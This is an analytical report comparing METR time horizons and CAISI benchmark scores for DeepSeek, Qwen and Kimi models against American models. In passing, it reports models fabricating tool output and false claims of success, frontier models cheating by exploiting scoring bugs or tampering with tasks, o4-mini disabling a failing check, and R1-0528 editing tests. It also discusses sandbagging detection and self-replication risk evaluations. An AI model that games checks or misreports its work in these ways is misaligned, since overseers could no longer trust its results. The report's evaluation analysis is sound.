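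On the general tests, METR found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o, and the gap between them was much larger than the gap between V3 and R1. The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, since the two models may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that the problem lay in how DeepSeek had trained R1 rather than in chain-of-thought reasoning itself.

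Another possible explanation is that reasoning models think when they should act. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified with 19 models working as agents. The October Claude rated the record of each run from 0 to 10, giving higher ratings to agents that relied on their own predictions instead of checking them against the computer's output. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher ratings fixed fewer bugs.

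R1 was an exception. Its rating was close to V3's, so this kind of overthinking can't explain why R1 did no better than V3. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that R1 avoided the problem because of its size and because DeepSeek used little reinforcement learning on software tasks. The second explanation is a guess, and it seems to conflict with the idea that R1 needed more of that training. Both could be true if what matters is whether the training includes real interaction with a computer.

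Their results for o1 show that the way a model issues commands can easily hide its ability. o1 repaired 47.7% of the faults with its built-in format for calling tools, but only 29.1% without it. R1 had no such format when METR tested it. Having one might not have helped R1 as much, since o1 improved only from 36% to 41% on a different test of tool use.

### How the agents failed

METR's staff found R1 strong at mathematics and programming. When it understood a task, it could sometimes write a medium-length program correctly in one go. Its failures mostly came from the agent loop.

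R1 sometimes wrote a command in its chain of thought and then made up the output before the scaffold had run anything. If it made up output showing that a program had passed all its tests, for example, it could then build on or submit a program that didn't work.

It also sometimes gave no command in a reply and sometimes several, though METR had told it to give exactly one. When it gave several, METR's scaffold ran only the first and discarded the rest. Cuadron and colleagues saw other reasoning models issue several actions at once after running into errors, writing each one as if the previous one had succeeded.

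Perhaps R1's most damaging weakness was that it recovered badly from mistakes. It repeatedly tried and failed to fix its own faulty code, when it might have done better to delete the code and start over. On a long task, poor recovery matters more than the mistakes themselves. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step and can never recover. It would get through 10 steps 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. People make mistakes at least that often, but they usually notice and fix them.

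R1's thinking was also long and repetitive. It revisited its decisions, redid work and occasionally switched languages. It couldn't shorten its thinking even when METR told it that its token budget was nearly used up. METR had given R1 four times as many tokens as V3 and thought an even higher limit might help. But slow thinking doesn't seem to explain the RE-Bench results, because R1 divided its time between thinking and running commands much as other models did.

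V3 failed in cruder ways. It sometimes kept repeating the same action, or repeated a phrase for the rest of the run. It made simple arithmetic mistakes, such as misjudging which of two decimal numbers was larger, and so misread the logs that showed whether its score was going up. It also declared problems solved when it had no solution. METR thought DeepSeek had trained V3 as a chatbot rather than an agent, and that the loops sometimes resembled the output of a model with no such training.

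In both reports, METR speculates that basic training for agency could make the models significantly better agents. But in the V3 report's summary, METR also speculates that much more elicitation, including this kind of training, wouldn't significantly change the results. METR ran no experiment to determine which guess is right. The models' failures make the more optimistic one plausible, since it seems a model could learn fairly quickly to issue one command and wait for the output. Recovering from mistakes may be harder to teach.

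In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), as in METR's RE-Bench results, R1 scored close to GPT-4o and far behind o1 and the October Claude. Agents had up to 12 hours to reproduce the results of a recent machine learning paper from scratch, and a model graded their work against checklists totaling 8,316 requirements across 20 papers. R1 scored 6.0%, GPT-4o 4.1%, o1 13.2% and the October Claude 21.0%. The test didn't include V3, so it doesn't measure how much R1's reasoning added.

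All the models in *PaperBench* except Claude often stopped early, either because they believed they had finished or because they met a problem they couldn't solve. When the evaluators removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. They didn't try this with R1, so its score of 6.0% may well understate what it could do.

### How much weight the results can bear

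METR describes its elicitation of R1 as only moderate and that of V3 as basic. It spent less time on V3 than on other models. Less than a week of changes to R1's scaffold noticeably improved the model's performance on the development tasks, and it is unknown how much more a few months of work would have improved it.

METR excluded about 3% of R1's runs because the hosting company's servers were so unreliable that the runs exceeded their time limit. That is probably too few runs to change the time horizon much. METR also excluded every run that ended in a server error, which may have overstated the agents' performance, since an agent that carelessly crashes its own machine should count as having failed.

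METR didn't check whether either model was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). It reports no sign of sandbagging, but its methods wouldn't reliably have detected it, so the results rest on the assumption that neither model was sandbagging.

The comparison with American models has a further weakness. METR picked the scaffold that worked best for each model, so the agents didn't all run on the same software. This is a reasonable way to compare the models at their best, but only if METR put similar effort into each one, and it says it didn't for V3.

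All of these problems except the discarded crashes would tend to make the DeepSeek models look weaker than they were, so the reports don't set an upper limit on what the two models could do. METR found no sign that V3 or R1 was more capable of autonomous work than models already available, and no strong evidence that either could carry out cyberattacks, copy itself to other machines or do general tasks better than an expert who spends more than half an hour on them. A fair amount of extra elicitation wouldn't change this conclusion, since R1 would have had to overtake the October Claude, which was well ahead of it.

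R1's one clear advantage was its price. METR found that it performed about as well as the best models of seven months earlier while costing 5 to 28 times less, depending on the hosting company. METR doesn't show how it calculated this range. If it compared prices per token, the saving on a finished task would be smaller, because R1 used so many tokens to think. METR's tests also didn't take price into account. RE-Bench limits an agent's time but not its spending, and on a fixed budget R1 could have made many more attempts than an expensive model. METR expected agents in general to do meaningfully better with more attempts, but R1's results with 32 attempts suggest that extra attempts wouldn't have closed the gap to o1.

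METR's guess about training for agency matters more for V3 and R1 than it would for closed models, because their weights are open. Anyone with enough hardware could have trained either model to work as an agent without DeepSeek's permission and without METR seeing the result. DeepSeek was also planning such training. Guo and colleagues wrote that they expected to fix R1's trouble with tools in the next version and to give future versions more training on software engineering.

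## Later time horizons for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models

METR published results for Chinese models twice more in 2025. On 27 June it released a report on DeepSeek and Qwen models, and on 19 November it added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to its online chart. K2 Thinking had the longest 50% time horizon of these models, at 58 minutes. That was about a third of the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model that METR added the same day.

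### The June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen

METR described the June evaluations as preliminary. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024, which were all American and closed.

The horizons on METR's chart fit that conclusion. R1-0528, the May 2025 version of R1, has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 41 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. By the time R1-0528 came out, however, OpenAI had released o3, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, with a horizon of 86 minutes.

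METR's conclusion mentions only DeepSeek. The two Qwen models on the chart, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, were twelve and nine months old when METR published the report. Their horizons of 2 and 5 minutes show where Alibaba stood in 2024, not how good its newest models were in mid-2025.

The table gives METR's time horizons for Chinese models. It pairs each with an American model from the same month if METR measured both on the same suite.

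| Chinese model | Release | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | American model (50% / 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 1.0 | 2 min | 25 sec | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version (19 min / 3 min) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 1.0 | 5 min | 56 sec | o1-preview (22 min / 5 min) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Early 2025, revised | Under 33 min | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 1.0 | 18 min | 4 min | o1 (41 min / 6 min) |
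| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Early 2025, revised | Over 35 min | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 1.0 | 32 min | 4 min | Claude Opus 4 (86 min / 21 min) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1.0 | 58 min | 12 min | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 min / 32 min) |

V3 appears twice, and its horizon on version 1.0 is little more than half of what METR reported in March 2025. The model was the same, but version 1.0 is a larger suite with many much shorter tasks. V3's rank hardly changed, despite the large drop in its measured horizon. In its February report, METR placed V3 level with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on version 1.0 the two are a minute apart.

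DeepSeek's May update probably improved R1, even though the listed horizon falls from 35 minutes for the January model to 32 for the May model. The two figures are not directly comparable because only the May figure is from version 1.0. METR found the January model slightly stronger than o1-preview, whose horizon on version 1.0 is 22 minutes, so the January model would probably have scored somewhere in the twenties on that version.

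An improvement is harder to see at an 80% success rate. R1-0528's 50% horizon is nearly twice V3's, but both have an 80% horizon of 4 minutes. R1-0528 may be able to do more of the long tasks without being more dependable on the short ones. The result may also reflect noise in the slope, since R1-0528's two horizons differ by a factor of eight instead of the usual four to six.

### Did the gap narrow?

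The American model's 50% horizon was about nine times as long as the Chinese model's in June 2024, four times in September and 2.3 times in December. The ratio then rose slightly, to 2.7 in May 2025 and 3.0 in November. One possible reading is that Chinese developers narrowed the gap quickly during 2024 and then stopped gaining.

The evidence for the first half of this account is weak. The early ratios come from Alibaba's two Qwen models, which may not have been the strongest Chinese models in the months they were released, while the later ratios come from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Rounding to the nearest minute can also noticeably change a ratio when the horizon is as short as 2 minutes.

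The difference in ability between Chinese and US models may be growing even if the ratio of their time horizons stays near three. Qwen2.5-72B and o1-preview both have time horizons between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are nearly equally hard for AI models, so the difference in ability between the two may have been smaller than their fourfold ratio suggests. K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both have time horizons above that range, where each further doubling takes a larger improvement.

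### How cheating affects a horizon

By June 2025, cheating had become a practical problem for METR's measurements. Three weeks before the DeepSeek and Qwen report, METR described recent frontier models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task setup. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so they didn't cheat because they misunderstood what users wanted.

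In its standard procedure, METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual inspection. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide on any score changes before METR fits the curve.

These decisions can change a time horizon substantially. Suppose an agent passes half of its runs on one-hour tasks, and reviewers find that a fifth of those passes were cheating. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate at one hour to 40%. If the agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, and the recount lowers its odds by the same proportion at every length, its 50% horizon drops from 60 minutes to about 38. Frequent undetected cheating can therefore make a model look much more capable than one that doesn't cheat.

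A model's written reasoning helps reviewers find such cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR had no such help with DeepSeek and Qwen, because neither company took part. It could read whatever reasoning an open-weight model wrote out, but it couldn't ask the developer how the model was trained.

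### Kimi K2 Thinking

METR was getting faster at testing Chinese models. It published its results for V3 and R1 more than six weeks after their release, and its report on R1-0528's generation of models 30 days after R1-0528 came out. K2 Thinking was on the chart 13 days after its release.

K2 Thinking's horizon of 58 minutes is almost the same as the 56 minutes measured on the same suite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At an 80% success rate, K2 Thinking's horizon is slightly shorter, at 12 minutes compared with 15.

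K2 Thinking also had the longest horizon of any open-weight model that METR had measured. The previous leader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, has a horizon of 45 minutes, well above R1-0528's. For about three months, the United States therefore led among the open-weight models METR had measured, while the best models overall were closed American ones with horizons of two hours or more.

The gap between K2 Thinking and those closed models depends on the comparison date and the success rate. When Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November, GPT-5 had the longest American horizon on version 1.0, at 138 minutes, 2.4 times K2 Thinking's. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max raised the ratio to 3.0 less than two weeks later. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month and was eventually measured at 289 minutes, five times K2 Thinking's horizon.

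| American model | 50% horizon | Ratio to K2 Thinking | 80% horizon | Ratio to K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 2.4 | 27 min | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 3.0 | 32 min | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 5.0 | 27 min | 2.3 |

At the 80% success threshold, Claude Opus 4.5 has no lead over GPT-5, and K2 Thinking trails each of them by less than a factor of three. The fivefold gap reflects Claude Opus 4.5's ability to do more of the very long tasks, but it would be misleading as a comparison with K2 Thinking on half-hour tasks.

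All of these figures are rough. If METR's usual margin of a factor of two in each direction applied here, K2 Thinking's horizon would be between half an hour and two hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's between an hour and a half and six hours. The ranges overlap slightly, but both models were tested on the same suite, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why K2 Thinking is so far behind.

The 58-minute time horizon for K2 Thinking carries the note "inference via Novita AI", meaning that the hosting company Novita ran the model. No other model on the list has such a note. A fault in Novita's setup could have lowered the result.

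METR also examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in much more depth than K2 Thinking. It evaluated Codex-Max in partnership with OpenAI and published a report in which it judged the model unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by improving itself or by spreading out of human control. METR included K2 Thinking on the chart but published no report on it. The finding on Codex-Max is some indirect reassurance about K2 Thinking, since a model with a third of the horizon should be less able to do either. But it doesn't cover what people might do with K2 Thinking's weights after further training.

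### Would a second attempt close the gap?

A short LessWrong post argues that the gap matters less than it appears to because Chinese models are cheap. It claims that on METR's tasks, a Chinese model can usually match the best American model of its time by trying twice, and that the two attempts still cost less than one by the American model.

The calculation takes the task length at which the American model succeeds half the time and looks up the Chinese model's chance of success on its own fitted curve. It then asks how many attempts would bring the chance of at least one success up to 50%. K2 Thinking's horizons of 58 and 12 minutes imply a slope of about 0.61 per doubling. On a task of 173 minutes, which is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon, the curve gives K2 Thinking a 28% chance. If the attempts are independent, two of them give

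1 − (1 − 0.28)² = 48%

which is practically a tie. At Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes, K2 Thinking's chance is only about 20%, and it needs three attempts to get to 48%. The post also singles out this pair as the one where two attempts aren't enough.

The weak point is the assumption that attempts are independent, as a commenter under the post objected. A 28% average could mean that K2 Thinking has a 28% chance on every task of that length, or that it always solves 28% of such tasks and never solves the others, in which case a second attempt would not help. METR's data as a whole is closer to the second case, since repeated runs of the same task all pass or all fail far more often than independence would predict.

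The post's author then went back to METR's results for individual tasks of more than an hour and agreed that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain length, K2 Thinking almost always failed, including on tasks that the American models could solve. The author still thinks that retrying helps on tasks that K2 Thinking sometimes solves, which is reasonable. Retrying also requires a quick way to tell which attempt worked, and the post restricts its claim to work that is easy to check. A user with an American model can also try twice if the price is acceptable.

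### No Chinese models on version 1.1

The same post says that Time Horizon 1.1, METR's larger suite of January 2026, has no results for Chinese models, and METR's own records support this. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, and American models with values on both versions account for all 14. Every model METR then added to the chart up to 8 May 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. R1 therefore has no 1.1 horizon, and a third-party list that shows one probably labels an older estimate with the wrong version.

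METR says it left out some models because they were no longer publicly available, some very old ones because they would have needed a different scaffold, and others because they had been so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the estimated trend. It doesn't say which reason applies to which model, but the last seems the most likely for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, because their weights remain available and METR's trend follows the best models of each period. Leaving them out made sense for measuring that trend, but it removed the Chinese models from the version METR uses for all new work.

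Readers who look up an American model today will usually find its 1.1 value, which is just under four hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That is about four times K2 Thinking's 58 minutes, but the gap is threefold on the suite used to test both models.

For weaker models, the distortion goes the other way. The October 2024 Claude's time horizon fell from 30 minutes on version 1.0 to 20 minutes on version 1.1. R1-0528's 32 minutes on version 1.0 is about the same as Claude's result on that version, but would appear 60% higher if compared with Claude's result on version 1.1.

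### Coverage since K2 Thinking

METR's log lists no Chinese models between K2 Thinking and May 2026, although DeepSeek had released V3.2 and a preview of V4 Pro by then. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation reports up to September 2026, but the last one on a Chinese model is from June 2025. The four later reports cover GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and all were done in partnership with the developer.

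The 20 November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so Chinese ones would be eligible. However, Newsroom America's summary of the findings mentions no Chinese models.

METR attributes the gaps in its coverage mainly to limited capacity. It says measuring a time horizon takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first adapt the scaffold to the new model. They then launch about 1,000 runs, which should finish in a day but often need restarting because the infrastructure or a task breaks. After that, they review the runs for cheating and check that the model had enough tokens.

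Evaluating an open-weight model also means finding a reliable host that keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. METR could instead run the weights itself, as CAISI did with V4 Pro, but that takes a great deal of hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3.

METR also tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Testing the most capable models first makes sense if the main worry is that some model has become dangerous for the first time. That argument is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights if a later test finds a problem.

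A missing horizon isn't evidence that a model did badly. METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon. It says it publishes an estimate for any public model once it has one it can stand behind.

The newest Chinese model with a horizon on the chart is Moonshot's K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, at 58 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is 16 hours or more, but this gap of at least sixteen times doesn't show how far behind Chinese models were in 2026. The two horizons come from different suites, Moonshot released K2 Thinking five months before Anthropic's model, and several stronger Chinese models have come out since.

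### Imputed horizons

Researchers can estimate a time horizon for a model that METR hasn't tested, usually starting from an ability score such as Epoch AI's index. These estimates are called imputed because they fill in missing values from other data.

The first step is to collect the models that have both an ability score and a METR horizon. The next is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon,

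log₂ h = a + bE

where h is the horizon, E is the ability score, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. The untested model's score then goes into the equation in place of E. The 80% horizon needs a separate line. Forecasters may also have to recalculate the ability scores with newer benchmarks included, such as SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, because some recent models have results only on those.

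Suppose the line has horizons doubling with every 5 points of ability, and a score of 100 corresponds to one hour. A Chinese model with a score of 110 would then get an imputed horizon of four hours. If its score could be off by 3 points either way, the horizon could be between about 2 hours 40 minutes and 6 hours, before allowing for any error in the line itself.

For Chinese models, the line itself is the bigger concern. METR has measured few of them and none on version 1.1, so a line fitted to 1.1 horizons reflects only how American models turn benchmark ability into autonomous work. R1 is an example of what could go wrong, since it was far ahead of V3 on programming contests but practically tied with it on METR's tasks. An index that gave a lot of weight to contests would have predicted a much longer horizon for R1 than METR found. An index built mainly from agentic benchmarks should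 do better, but the imputation would still give two models with the same score the same horizon, even if one was unusually bad at recovering from its mistakes.

The line is also less trustworthy for the strongest models, because METR's own measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An imputed horizon of 30 hours would extend the line past what the suite can measure.

Naam doubts that METR's trend carries over to real research, and objects equally to extending it with Epoch AI's index. Even a perfect imputation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would only predict how the model would do on METR's tasks. Any imputed figure needs to be labeled "imputed" wherever it appears beside a measured one.

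## Software engineering scores in the US government's tests

METR's chart has no time horizon for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI has tested the model on software engineering, as it had several earlier Chinese models. V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

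### What a pass rate measures

A pass rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes with a given scaffold and token budget. Unlike a time horizon, it doesn't require timing humans on the tasks, and a large test makes it fairly precise. The standard error of V4 Pro's SWE-bench score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 2.8 percentage points, while METR's time horizons can be off by a factor of two.

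However, a pass rate depends on the difficulty of the tasks as much as on the model. The hypothetical model A described earlier, with a 50% horizon of 35 minutes, would score 75% on a test of 10-minute tasks and 23% on a test of 140-minute tasks. A reader couldn't work out from either score how long a job the model can handle unless someone had also timed people on the tasks. Pass rates are most useful for comparing models that took the same test under the same conditions.

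### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI developed SWE-bench Verified from real faults in 12 popular software projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. For each task, the agent gets a copy of the project and a description of the reported fault. It has to find and fix the faulty code, and a set of tests then checks the repair. The benchmark has 500 tasks, all in Python, and CAISI used 489 of them in its most recent published runs.

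Its biggest weakness is that the projects and their fixes are public, so a model may have read a fix during training or may look it up during the test. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test logs for cases of models looking up fixes. It had given agents internet access so they could install software the tasks required, and OpenAI's o3 used it to read newer versions of the code on 2 of 498 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 found later changes in some projects' stored histories, but never the fix itself.

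Code that doesn't repair anything can also pass the tests. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks this way. In one, an internal check was failing when it shouldn't have, and o4-mini turned the check off. Several models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, edited the tests, but this never worked because the scoring program restores the original tests before running them.

This kind of cheating probably had little effect on CAISI's comparisons. Five tasks out of 498 is about one percentage point, and CAISI found no successful cheating on SWE-bench by R1-0528, GPT-5 or Opus 4, though it warns that its search tool could have missed cases. Memorisation during training is harder to rule out, because it does not show up in the logs.

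Tests can also reject correct repairs. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) reports that the company Datacurve audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark inspired by the original SWE-bench. Datacurve found that the scoring programs rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. In one case, an agent solved the task but failed because the tests checked for a small function that existed only in the original programmer's version. Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, and its error rates don't apply to SWE-bench Verified, but a test written around one particular fix could also reject correct solutions there.

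Evaluators have also begun switching to other benchmarks because the best models now solve most of the tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit with no connection to CAISI, gives this reason in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* for switching its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro.

### PortBench

After an agent translates a PortBench program, CAISI runs the translation on hidden test cases and records the highest percentage passed, which apparently means the score of the agent's best version.

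This makes the scoring continuous, and a partly working translation earns partial credit, so V4 Pro's 44% doesn't mean it translated 44% of the programs successfully. An agent would score 40% if it translated four of ten programs perfectly and failed completely on the rest, or if each of its ten translations passed 40% of its test cases and none was fit to use.

CAISI hasn't published the number of programs in PortBench, but the test seems to be fairly small. V4 Pro's score has a standard error of 5.4 points, and results between 0 and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points. If CAISI calculated the error in the usual way, the score comes from at most about 86 separate results ((50 / 5.4)² ≈ 86). With a standard error that large, the test can detect a gap of 34 points but not one of five.

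### One agent and one budget for every model

CAISI tests all models with the same simple ReAct agent, while METR picks whichever scaffold works best for each model. CAISI's method keeps a better scaffold from giving any model an advantage, but a plain agent may suit some models better than others. CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the prompt, scaffold and token budget. *SWE-Effi* (2025), which rescored SWE-bench results by how well agents perform within a limited budget, treats the model and its scaffold as a single system.

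CAISI also gives every model the same budget on a given test. The budget is in weighted tokens, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines as

W = O + 0.23U + 0.02T

where O is the number of tokens the model writes, U is the number of input tokens it reads when repeats count only once, and T is its total input, including everything it rereads.

The small weight on T matters because an agent rereads its whole record at every step. If an agent writes 1,000 tokens per step and the computer sends back another 1,000, the agent's total input after n steps is about 1,000n² tokens.

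| Steps | Written (O) | New input (U) | Total input (T) | Weighted tokens (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.5 million | 111,500 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 323,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40 million | 1,046,000 |

This agent would use up CAISI's SWE-bench budget of 500,000 tokens after about 130 steps and its PortBench budget of 1 million after about 195. Doubling the budget allows only about 50% more steps because the agent rereads a longer record at each one. An agent that takes many short, cautious steps can therefore run out of tokens even if it writes very little. A model that thinks at length also runs out quickly, because everything it writes counts in full.

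The weights resemble the prices that AI companies charge. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, new input costs about 17% as much as output, and input that OpenAI's servers have recently processed costs under 2% as much. CAISI's budget therefore works roughly like a spending limit, although V4 Pro's prices follow a different pattern.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's first study of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) names the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Breakpoint as the study's software tests. In December, CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

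The table gives CAISI's SWE-bench scores for seven of these models, with METR's time horizons from version 1.0 where METR measured one.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (CAISI) | 50% horizon (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7% | 86 min |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 138 min |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2% | 58 min |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 44.6% | 32 min |
| gpt-oss | 42.6% | 45 min |
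| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.4% | – |

DeepSeek V3.1 came out seven months after R1 and solved more than twice as many tasks, but it trailed Opus 4 by 12 percentage points.

NIST, which houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber. On SWE-bench, this is true only in relative terms, since the scores were 66.7 and 54.8, a 22% difference but a gap of only 12 percentage points. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind". That is a strong description of a 12-point gap, and V3.1 was also 12 points ahead of gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models with downloadable weights.

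K2 Thinking scored 1.4 points higher than V3.1, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of about 500 tasks. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement overall. It still scored below GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were three and six months older. Its weakness was in agentic work, since it had the highest score of the seven models on SMT 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems.

K2 Thinking was behind the leading American models in both CAISI's and METR's results, but the size of the gap differed greatly. In CAISI's tests, it solved 89% as many SWE-bench tasks as GPT-5, but its time horizon in METR's tests was only 42% as long. GPT-5 and Opus 4 also ranked differently on the two measures. Opus 4 scored slightly higher on SWE-bench, but GPT-5's time horizon was 60% longer.

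One likely reason is the length of the tasks. METR's suite includes some that take people many hours, and GPT-5 can score higher on those. If most SWE-bench repairs are much shorter, being unusually good at long tasks does little to raise a model's score there. CAISI and METR also used different scaffolds, so task length may not be the only reason.

Alibaba's Qwen models don't appear in any of CAISI's tables of software scores, so these tests can't help fill the gap in METR's coverage of Qwen.

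### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of V4 Pro in May 2026. Its evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, followed two months later and included more American models. The table combines the software scores from both evaluations, with standard errors where CAISI gives them.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 80.1% ± 2.5 |
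| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% ± 1.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% ± 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% ± 2.8 | 43.8% ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

Eight months after V3.1's release, V4 Pro scored 19 points higher than V3.1 on SWE-bench. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two models may not have been tested under identical conditions. CAISI said in late 2025 that it was changing its set-up to prevent cheating, and the number of tasks also fell slightly.

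V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench than on SWE-bench, and chance can't explain the difference. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For SWE-bench, this is √(2.8² + 1.8²), or 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 14 points for the gap. The PortBench interval is about 22 to 46 points, so the two don't overlap.

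GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on either test, within the margin of error, although it came out almost two months later. On PortBench, both scored well below Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

### Why PortBench shows a larger gap

One common explanation for a small gap on SWE-bench is saturation, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that a stronger one has less room to show its advantage. Counting failures instead of successes partly corrects for this. V4 Pro failed 1.4 times as many SWE-bench tasks as GPT-5.5 and lost 2.6 times as many points on PortBench. These ratios differ less than the raw gaps of 7 and 34 points, but PortBench still shows the larger gap.

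Saturation also can't have limited GPT-5.5's score of 81% much, because Mythos Preview reached almost 90% with the same agent and budget, so GPT-5.5 failed some tasks that were solvable. GPT-5.5 instead seems less outstanding at software repair than at translating programs.

Another explanation is that V4 Pro had memorised some of the public repairs. This would raise its SWE-bench score without affecting its PortBench score, which fits CAISI's results. CAISI points to the difference between public and private tests when it compares its results with DeepSeek's more favourable ones.

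GPT-5.4 mini's scores make memorisation a less convincing explanation for V4 Pro's results in particular. The small OpenAI model is within three points of V4 Pro on both tests. If memorisation lifted V4 Pro's SWE-bench score by ten points, something must have lifted GPT-5.4 mini's by a similar amount. Both developers may have trained on the public projects, so memorisation could still make the test as a whole look easier than it should. But the two models' scores alone are not evidence that DeepSeek trained on those projects more than OpenAI did.

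The tests also require different skills. Repairing a program may mean changing only a few lines of code that already works, and the bug report often helps the agent find them. Translating a program means rewriting all of it in another language and reproducing many small details of its behaviour, some of which only the hidden test cases check. An early design mistake can affect everything the agent writes afterwards.

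Differences among the American models support this explanation best. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Neither saturation nor a general difference in ability would reverse the order like this. Anthropic's training may have favoured repairs, or GPT-5.5 may be unusually good at large rewrites. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.8 by 14 points on SWE-bench and by 17 on PortBench, which is half its PortBench gap to GPT-5.5. The contrast between the two tests is therefore partly due to comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5.5.

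Results from Datacurve's own benchmark, *DeepSWE*, also suggest that V4 Pro has trouble with larger jobs. The benchmark's tasks come from 91 projects in five languages, and their solutions need 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. V4 Pro scored 8%, compared with 70% for GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 24%, so V4 Pro was well behind a model it had matched in CAISI's tests. V4 Pro's result needs some caution because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, scored only 10%, which may be partly due to the scaffold or settings.

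The token budget could also have contributed to V4 Pro's low PortBench score. CAISI ran the model at its maximum thinking setting, which uses many output tokens, and translating code requires more writing than repairing it. CAISI doesn't report how many runs hit the limit. A rerun with 2 million weighted tokens would show whether V4 Pro ran out of tokens or lacked the ability to finish the work.

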